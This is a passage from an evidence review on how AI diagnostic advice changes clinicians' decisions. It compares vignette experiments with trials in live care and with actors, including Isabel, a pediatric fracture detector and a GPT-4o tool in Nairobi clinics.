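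To establish this, researchers would need to show that wrong advice makes doctors surer of a wrong diagnosis and that they then investigate less. The evidence for the first step is mixed. In the Swedish experiment, average confidence stayed level after wrong advice. It fell in the two studies mentioned earlier, though Jackson and colleagues found an exception. In the experiment by Roser and colleagues, endoscopists' confidence rose from 2.8 to 3.8 on a scale from 0 to 9 when they switched from a right answer to a wrong one. However, there were only 31 such switches, and the rise wasn't statistically significant.

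The internists who reported higher confidence on the four cases also asked for fewer additional tests, according to Becker's Hospital Review. They had no AI, though, and a doctor who has good reason to be confident should order fewer tests. Segal and colleagues found that clinicians who used the pediatric rheumatology program shortened their lists of possible diagnoses even when they had been right from the start. Their search narrowed, but in those cases they had nothing left to find. The family doctors tested by Kourtidis and colleagues requested about as much further information with a list of suggestions as without one.

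The mammography and autism studies both warn that confidence unsupported by accuracy could reinforce mistakes or endanger patients, but neither measured whether clinicians stopped investigating sooner. A direct experiment would give doctors a wrong suggestion that matches their own first diagnosis, offer them further tests, and compare how many they order with how many doctors order without advice.

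## How do test cases differ from practice, and which way does each difference push the result?

Vignette experiments probably overestimate how often advice changes a diagnosis, for better or for worse. The cases are harder than most real visits, the advice is often deliberately wrong, and participants can hardly avoid seeing it. But some differences push the other way. For example, a tired doctor who has used a reliable program for a year may check its advice less carefully than a volunteer who first saw the program an hour ago.

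### Harder cases and more wrong advice

Hard test cases make advice look more useful than it would be in ordinary practice. In the 1999 trial of Iliad and QMR, participants initially missed the correct diagnosis in about 60% of cases. Sánchez cites an estimated diagnostic error rate of about 5% in American outpatient care. At that rate, even a perfect program could correct only about five diagnoses in every 100 cases.

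The effect of easy cases on harm is less clear. As with the break-even point, doctors start with more correct diagnoses that a wrong suggestion could change, but the tool will probably be wrong less often.

Reader studies also include far more disease than a screening clinic would see. *Systematic review* (Boone, Halligan and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which six readers looked for lung clots on X-rays of the lung's arteries. They detected 60% of the clots when a fifth of the patients had one, and 75% when three-fifths did. If readers find more disease because they expect it, they leave less for an AI to find, and the experiment understates the AI's benefit. However, in a larger experiment with chest X-rays, raising the share of cases with an abnormality from 2% to 28% made no significant difference to accuracy.

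Frequent wrong advice in test cases inflates the number of lost diagnoses, but it may also make clinicians less complacent. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable. Even if clinicians were more complacent with a real tool, they would probably still lose fewer diagnoses because it makes far fewer errors. If a tool were wrong on 5% of cases instead of 30%, clinicians would have to be six times as likely to follow each error to lose as many diagnoses, which is impossible if they already follow more than one in six.

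Frequent errors could also make clinicians reject more good advice. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarizes research in which people's dependence on diagnostic automation increased with its reliability, but by less than it should have. An experiment with many planted errors may therefore understate how much correct advice clinicians would accept from a more reliable tool.

### Advice that nobody asked for

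Most experiments show doctors advice on every case, which overstates both the benefit and the harm of a tool that doctors open only when they feel unsure. When they feel sure of a diagnosis, they don't see the tool's advice, so it can't correct a wrong answer or lead them to abandon a right one.

Most experiments are too short for participants to build the trust that comes with months of use. Challen and colleagues write that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift. A volunteer working through six vignettes in a quiet hour is in none of these situations, so the experiment may understate how often clinicians would follow wrong suggestions in practice.

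But experience with a program can also reduce trust in it. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expected it to be perfect. A doctor who has seen a program make one absurd suggestion might ignore the good ones that follow, in which case the experiment would overstate the program's benefit in practice.

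Time pressure is easier to test. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. They had limited time for half of the images. Time pressure didn't make them abandon accurate estimates for the AI's inaccurate ones more often, but when they did so under time pressure, they ended up further from the truth. Hurrying also made them less accurate when they worked alone, and the AI's help made up for some of that loss.

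An experiment without time pressure may therefore understate both how much AI suggestions help and how much they harm. But these experts could move partway toward the AI's number, whereas a doctor choosing between pneumonia and a blood clot has to pick one. Earlier studies, mostly outside medicine, have found mixed results on whether hurried people rely on automation more or less. Interruptions probably make checking harder too, since a doctor called away mid-case has to work out where they left off.

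### A page in place of a patient

A written case includes facts that a real patient might mention only if asked, such as a recent flight. Vignettes therefore tend to overstate how accurate both the doctor and the program would be in practice. They could overstate or understate how much the program helps, because its advice is better but the doctor makes fewer mistakes for it to correct.

Researchers check vignettes against practice by training actors to present a particular illness and sending them to clinics unannounced. Kwan, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, explain that researchers know the correct diagnosis, and that doctors don't change their behavior because they don't know they are being observed. They add that actors are trained not to mislead the doctor, while many real patients give a confused account of their symptoms.

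John Peabody's team twice compared actors' reports of their medical visits with the records of those visits and with vignettes of the same cases. *Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (2000) reports the first comparison, and UCSF's *Study finds computer "vignette" to be effective new way to measure quality* (2004) describes the second. The table shows the average quality scores, which cover everything from taking a history to treatment.

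| | Actors' reports | Vignettes | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, 20 physicians | 76% | 71% | 66% |
| 2004, 116 physicians | 73% | 68% | 63% |

Physicians scored about five points lower on vignettes than with actors, and the vignette scores were closer to those from the actors' reports than the scores from records were. This is good evidence that vignettes can measure the average quality of a group's care, but weaker evidence about diagnosis, which was only one part of the score. Peabody's cases were also common outpatient conditions such as diabetes and depression, and *Surveys in clinical research* warns that most evidence for the validity of vignettes comes from low-risk conditions. None of this research tested how physicians respond to advice.

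Elsewhere, doctors have done far better on vignettes than in person, a difference researchers call the know-do gap. In *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China*, village and township doctors managed 81% of tuberculosis vignettes correctly, 45 percentage points more than when actors presented the disease. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes a similar comparison in Delhi, where the use of chest X-rays or sputum tests was 62 percentage points higher on vignettes.

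A large know-do gap means that doctors make more mistakes in practice than on vignettes, but a program may not correct the extra mistakes. A doctor who knows that a long cough calls for an X-ray and still doesn't order one may also not order it when a program suggests tuberculosis. If so, the experiment would overstate the benefit to patients.

The layout of a test also affects what clinicians do. *The Agreement Between Virtual Patient and Unannounced Standardized Patient Assessments* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2022) compared how 80 Chinese primary care clinicians handled simulated patients on a screen and actors in person. Diagnoses in the two settings agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.32). The clinicians performed 34% of the necessary physical examinations on screen, where the software listed every option, but only 11% with actors. They asked 13% of the necessary history questions on screen,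 where they had to find them by typing keywords, and 19% in person. A menu of options can evidently remind clinicians of things they would otherwise forget, even before any program gives advice.

### Nothing at stake

Misdiagnosing a vignette harms no patient, so participants may try less hard than they would at work. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic, mixed with others that were new to them. The radiologists had performed significantly better in the clinic (p = .035), and their performance there had varied less from one radiologist to another.

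Boone and colleagues found two other studies in which readers did better in the clinic than in the laboratory. They suggest that readers may do worse in the laboratory because they know their answers have no consequences, because they lack clinical information, or because they read large numbers of images outside normal working hours. In one of the studies, laboratory readers did significantly better when they could see the patients' clinical information.

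However, the radiologists tested by Gur and colleagues had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory, according to Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) in *Screening Mammography*. The software may therefore explain some of the clinic's advantage. Soh and colleagues kept conditions more alike when they had ten Australian screen readers each reread 200 of their own cases. With earlier mammograms available for comparison, agreement between the test and the clinic was 0.72 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect. That is close to the 0.77 for other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions.

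Soh's readers also seemed to catch more cancers in the test than in the clinic, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The choice of cases could explain this. The researchers planned each set to include ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that she had missed. A reader who normally catches more than half of all cancers would probably catch more than ten of these twenty the second time, even if she read them in the clinic again.

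If readers are less careful in the laboratory than in practice, they will make more mistakes for the AI to correct and may also check its advice less, so the experiment would overstate both benefit and harm. But real consequences might not make doctors more independent of the AI, because, as Sánchez points out, a doctor may be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. He cites a September 2026 article reporting that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

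### From a wrong suggestion to a hurt patient

A tool harms a patient in the way these experiments study only if the doctor consults it, its advice is wrong, the doctor abandons a correct diagnosis, nobody catches the mistake in time, and the mistake affects the patient's health. The benefit of a correct suggestion depends on a similar series of steps. The table follows 1,000 visits through both series. All the numbers are invented, and each percentage applies to the visits left after the previous step.

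| Step | Harm | Visits left | Benefit | Visits left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor consults the tool | 40% | 400 | 40% | 400 |
| Advice is wrong (harm) or right (benefit) | 10% | 40 | 90% | 360 |
| Doctor was right at first (harm) or wrong (benefit) | 50% | 20 | 10% | 36 |
| Doctor switches to the tool's answer | 30% | 6 | 50% | 18 |
| Nobody else catches the doctor's mistake in time (harm), or would have (benefit) | 50% | 3 | 50% | 9 |
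| The mistake hurts the patient (harm), or would have (benefit) | 33% | 1 | 33% | 3 |

In this example, the tool hurts one patient and spares three. A vignette experiment can estimate only the switching step well, and even that estimate may be wrong if trust or time pressure changes how doctors respond. Researchers usually decide who sees the advice, and when they plant errors, they also decide how often the advice is wrong. Their choice of cases largely determines how often doctors are right at first. The experiment normally ends before the last two steps.

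Suppose researchers tested the same tool on 1,000 answers, showed everyone the advice, made half of it wrong, and chose cases that doctors initially got right half the time. If doctors switched at the same rates as in the 1,000 visits, they would lose 75 correct diagnoses and gain 125, compared with six lost and 18 gained in the visits. The experiment would greatly exaggerate both losses and gains but make the ratio of gains to losses look worse than it was, with fewer than two gains for each loss instead of three.

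In practice, later tests and colleagues catch some mistakes. The missed cancers in Soh's test sets were ones that second or third readers had spotted. Geijer and Geijer (2018) reviewed 46 articles on second readings in radiology and found that the rate of disagreement ranged from 0.4% to 22%, depending on the setting. An experiment that leaves out these later checks overstates both the harm and the benefit of advice, because somebody might have caught the mistakes that the advice caused or corrected.

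These two effects need not cancel out. Suppose the doctor's colleagues see the same AI output and are misled too, so they catch none of the six mistakes it causes. Suppose also that routine tests would have caught 80% of the 18 mistakes it corrects. The tool would then harm two patients and prevent harm to about one, but a vignette experiment would give the same result as before.

### What vignettes can still show

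Vignettes are better for comparing designs of a tool than for predicting how many patients it will harm. Malhotra and Wig (2004), in *Standardized "Malhotra-Wig Vignettes" for Research in India*, note that researchers using vignettes can vary several features of a case at once, which they couldn't do by observing real visits, and can avoid many of the ethical problems of observation. If researchers randomly assign clinicians to see advice before or after making their own diagnosis, both groups have the same hard cases, the same quiet room and the same lack of consequences, so these conditions can't explain a difference between the groups.

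The design that works better in an experiment is therefore likely to work better in a clinic, though the size of its advantage may change. There will be exceptions. For example, a long explanation might help a volunteer who has ten minutes for each case but not a doctor who has no time to read it.

An experiment can also reveal a hazard before it affects patients. If radiologists miss visible cancers because a fake AI labeled them normal, a manufacturer has reason to change how its software reports a normal result, even without knowing how often the problem would occur in practice. The same hazard would be slow to find in a clinic. In the invented example, doctors lose a correct diagnosis in about one of 170 visits, compared with about one of 13 answers in the experiment. A hospital would rarely notice the loss because nobody records what the doctor thought before opening the tool.

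Using a real tool's error rate would make an experiment more realistic but much longer. If the tool had been wrong on 5% of cases, Dratsch and colleagues would have needed 240 mammograms instead of 40 to show each radiologist 12 wrong suggestions.

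## What have studies with real patients and actors found?

Diagnostic advice has usually helped less with real patients than on vignettes, and no study in live care showed a clear improvement in patients' health. Results were more encouraging in a simulation with actors and in reviews of clinicians' notes. No study with real patients or actors has counted how many correct diagnoses clinicians gave up because of wrong advice, though two came fairly close.

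### Actors in a London consulting room

The British researchers who had tested early lists of suggested diagnoses on GPs later built a prototype that shows such a list in the patient's electronic record. Thirty-four London GPs each saw 12 actors in ten-minute appointments. They used their usual record system for the first six and, on a later day, the prototype for the other six. When a GP entered the reason for the visit, such as chest pain, the prototype listed about 20 possible diagnoses, with the common ones first.

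The GPs' working diagnosis was correct in 49.5% of consultations with the usual system and 58% with the prototype. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.41 times as high with the prototype (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 1.77). With the prototype, the GPs didn't order significantly more tests or take significantly longer, and the actors were about equally satisfied.

This supports the earlier finding that early lists help, since the GPs had to question a person in front of them and still gained slightly more than the six points in the original trial. They always used the prototype in their second session, but accuracy did not clearly improve during either session, so practice probably doesn't explain the gain. A bigger limitation is that the researchers had prepared the lists for these particular patients. Nine GPs also said they would not expect to see so many serious cases in one session.

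### Isabel in children's units

Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues (2006), in *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice*, tested Isabel in four British hospitals over five months. Junior doctors could consult it whenever they felt unsure about a child with an acute medical problem. They recorded their diagnoses and plans before seeing its suggestions and could then change their own entries, as in the vignette experiment with Isabel.

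The doctors tried to consult Isabel for 595 of the 6,903 eligible children and saw its suggestions for between 125 and 177, or about 2% of those eligible. Many attempts failed because connections were slow and there were too few computers. Some doctors also found it cumbersome to record all their decisions first, which the ordinary version of Isabel didn't require.

A panel of consultants reviewed the 104 cases with available medical records. In 47 of them, the doctor's list before the advice left out a diagnosis that the panel considered essential. After the advice, that number fell to 34. In three cases, the doctor added the child's eventual discharge diagnosis. Doctors deleted no clinically significant diagnosis, but as with the vignettes, they mostly added to their lists.

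The study therefore supports the vignette findings about what doctors do once they see Isabel's suggestions. It also shows that the suggestions can have little overall effect when doctors seldom see them. Three added diagnoses among 6,903 children is about one in 2,300. Even if all 595 attempts had succeeded and helped at the same rate, the figure would have been only about one in 400.

### Isabel in Swiss emergency departments

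In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues (2025) dealt with low use by making Isabel compulsory. Four Swiss emergency departments alternated between periods with and without it, in a randomly assigned order. The 1,204 patients had abdominal pain, a fever of unknown origin, fainting or vague symptoms such as weakness. Nurses reminded the physicians to use Isabel, and the physicians used it for 519 of the 559 patients in the Isabel periods.

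The main outcome was a composite that counted any patient who, within 14 days, died, needed unscheduled care or had a change of diagnosis, or who unexpectedly went from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours.

| | With Isabel | Without Isabel | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite outcome | 18% | 18% | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Diagnosis changed by follow-up | 7% | 9% | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
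| Unscheduled care within 14 days | 12% | 11% | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |
| Unscheduled care within 7 days | 10% | 7% | 1.60 (1.05 to 2.45) |

Isabel was no better than usual care. The increase in unscheduled care within a week was statistically significant, but the researchers compared more than a dozen secondary outcomes, so one such difference could easily arise by chance. They attributed none of the serious adverse events to the study.

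One reason Isabel helped on vignettes but not in the Swiss trial is that the trial had much less to correct than most vignette experiments. Only 9% of the Swiss patients without Isabel had a change of diagnosis. In the vignette experiment by Sibbald and colleagues, using Isabel after reading the whole case corrected, on net, about one in nine wrong lists. The same rate in Switzerland would have helped about one patient in 100, and by a rough calculation, a trial would need about 25,000 patients to detect that reliably. The Swiss trial was large enough to detect only a fall of at least about five percentage points in the composite outcome, so its result contradicts the vignette findings less than it seems.

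Isabel also seems to have had little influence on physicians' final diagnoses. With Isabel, physicians recorded no alternative to their main diagnosis for 79% of patients leaving the emergency department, compared with 78% without it. They might have considered more possibilities earlier and ruled them out with tests. In both groups, a senior doctor discussed every case with the resident and might have raised some of Isabel's useful suggestions anyway.

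The composite outcome was also a fairly imprecise measure of diagnostic error. Two senior emergency physicians reviewed 100 patients' records and found a missed chance to make the diagnosis in 54% of those with the outcome and 4% of those without it. So nearly half of the patients counted as having a possible diagnostic problem apparently had none. Isabel could have prevented some errors without changing the outcome rate much. The confidence interval is compatible with a fall in that rate from 18% to about 14%, or a rise to about 23%.

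Hautz and colleagues add that many errors in a hospital happen because nobody collects the relevant information, which a program like Isabel is unlikely to fix.

Timing is a less convincing explanation. The researchers cite the experiment by Sibbald and colleagues as evidence that Isabel works better early, but the group that used it late did better. The Swiss residents consulted Isabel after taking a history and examining the patient, so their timing was closer to the late group's.

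### A fracture detector on alternate days

In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* (Deffaa, Pape and colleagues, 2026), junior surgeons at a German university hospital read children's X-rays in the evenings and at night. Every second day, they could see the output of a commercial AI that was right in 95.1% of cases. At least two pediatric radiologists reviewed all the X-rays the next day, and the hospital recalled children when a correction required it.

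The radiologists revised the diagnosis in 35 of 405 examinations without AI (8.6%) and 15 of 262 with it (5.7%). The risk of a revision with AI was 0.66 times the risk without it (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 1.19), so chance could explain the difference. A study would need roughly 2,500 children to reliably detect a true difference of this size, and this one had 667.

The difference is in the direction expected from reader studies. The junior surgeons with AI were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone, as in many of those studies. But their confidence was the same with and without AI, whereas the radiology residents became more confident after seeing AI output on mammograms.

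Few of the mistakes had serious consequences. Correcting them led to a relevant change in treatment for only eight children diagnosed without AI and one diagnosed with it. This fits the argument that experiments without later checks overstate both the benefit and the harm of advice. The researchers question whether a larger trial at a hospital like theirs would be worthwhile, though AI might help more where no specialist looks at the X-rays the next morning.

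The surgeons didn't record a reading before seeing the AI's output. Some of the 15 revisions might have been mistakes that the AI caused, and others might have been mistakes that it flagged but the surgeon ignored.

### Language models in Nairobi

The largest live tests of language models took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship, see most of the patients. A GPT-4o tool called AI Consult reads the record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician with a warning, which she can override.

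Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool over nearly 40,000 visits. Penda had randomly given it to half of its clinicians. Independent physicians read the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing who had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors among clinicians who had it, or about one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

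In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomized trial in the same network, measured patient outcomes more carefully. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool may have modestly reduced treatment failure, but the trial doesn't establish that it did.

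Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, and the odds that they considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high as for clinicians without it. Better diagnoses may have made little difference to outcomes because most patients in primary care recover anyway. The comparison group may also have already learned from AI, since Penda's staff had used an earlier version of the tool in nearly half of consultations during three months of 2024.

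The trial supports the vignette finding that clinicians often ignore good advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Of the 1,000 alerts, clinicians followed the advice fully in 195, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. In the earlier study, clinicians initially left almost as many red warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them. They resolved more only after Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with their peers. A vignette experiment that shows a volunteer advice for an hour would miss both the initial neglect and the effect of coaching.

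### Better notes or better diagnoses?

Results from Nigeria raise doubts about using notes to judge diagnoses. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers at two clinics in Kano examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician then independently examined and treated each patient, and later judged both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

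The health workers changed a diagnosis in 41% of the notes and said the model had helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. But the physicians thought that about 43% of plans were missing a needed diagnosis both before and after the feedback. The share of plans with an incorrect or unnecessary diagnosis also hardly changed, at about 19%.

Academic physicians who had not met the patients also reviewed the notes for 59 of them. They judged that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found only a four-point reduction, which could easily be chance. A language model can make a note more complete and consistent even if the health worker has misunderstood the patient. For example, if the health worker never asked the woman with the lung clot about her leg, the revised note might describe excellent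 care for pneumonia but miss the clot.

The improvement that reviewers saw in Nairobi may therefore overstate the improvement in diagnosis. This isn't certain, because the researchers chose the 59 cases partly for their large errors, and the academic physicians had more training than those in the clinics. Much of the disagreement also seemed to be about treating high blood pressure. The Nigerian health workers also had less medical responsibility than Penda's clinicians, and saw the feedback only after finishing a plan.

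The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They followed the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance, whereas vignette experiments had suggested that clinicians can distinguish good advice from bad to some extent.

### An average of five trials

*Impact of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems on Diagnostic Accuracy* (2026) combines five randomized trials, four on medical images and one on lists of possible diagnoses. None tested a language model. On average, AI improved accuracy by a small amount, 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.362). Without the trial that had the largest effect, the average falls to 0.14 and is no longer statistically significant.

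Even this modest result is hard to trust. The review gives an average of 0.38 for the four imaging trials and 0.02 for the fifth. Weighting all five equally would give an overall average of about 0.31, and the fifth trial should count for less because it had only 58 physicians. The review also describes its largest trial as a study of chest X-rays, but the title in its reference list is about bleeding in the brain. Its total of 12,657 "participants" counts both patients and physicians. The review is weak evidence about how well AI works in practice, and it doesn't report how many correct diagnoses were lost because of wrong advice.

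### How close did anyone come to counting the losses?

To count lost diagnoses in a clinic, researchers need to know what the clinician thought before the advice, whether the advice was right, and what the patient actually had. The Swiss and German studies didn't record what clinicians thought before the advice. The Nigerian researchers recorded plans before and after the advice but reported only the overall change, so gains and losses could have canceled out. Researchers in the British study of Isabel looked for deleted diagnoses in only 104 cases and found none that mattered.

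The closest count for a language model comes from *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the earlier version of Penda's tool, which clinicians had to open themselves. Physicians examined 1,469 records from 2024 and judged that the model had given potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Of these, they judged that the clinician had adopted the advice fully in 25 and partly in 42. In 118 records, the tool had helped remove or reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes.

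That is 118 improvements and 67 adoptions of harmful advice, a ratio slightly worse than the two gains for each loss in the 1999 trial of Iliad and QMR. But these aren't counts of diagnoses. The most common problem with the harmful advice was an inappropriate drug, and only 17 of the 115 harmful responses contained an incorrect diagnosis. Clinicians who adopted harmful advice may also not have been right beforehand. Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice, while the tool helped with only about a fifth of the risks in their original notes, so they don't seem to have been good at choosing which advice to follow.

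Follow-up found no patients harmed by the 67 adopted recommendations. The researchers in the two later Nairobi studies also traced no harm to the tool's advice, although the randomized trial had six deaths and 27 hospitalizations. However, iAfrica reports that two patients died during the study by Korom and colleagues, and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI alerts.

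Reports of no harm also depend on who reviews the responses. Penda's own quality team checked 100 uses of the earlier version and rated no responses unsafe, but at the rate the later reviewers found, about eight would have been potentially harmful. Rare injuries would be even harder to detect, and the randomized trial's researchers estimate that measuring even modest differences in deaths or hospitalizations would take more than 100,000 patients.

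Penda's software could allow a better count. In the study by Korom and colleagues, it also ran silently for clinicians without access and stored the advice they would have seen. If physicians identified the wrong advice in both groups, they could compare how often clinicians made the same mistake as the software when they saw its advice and when they didn't, as researchers did in the simulated consultations in Madrid.
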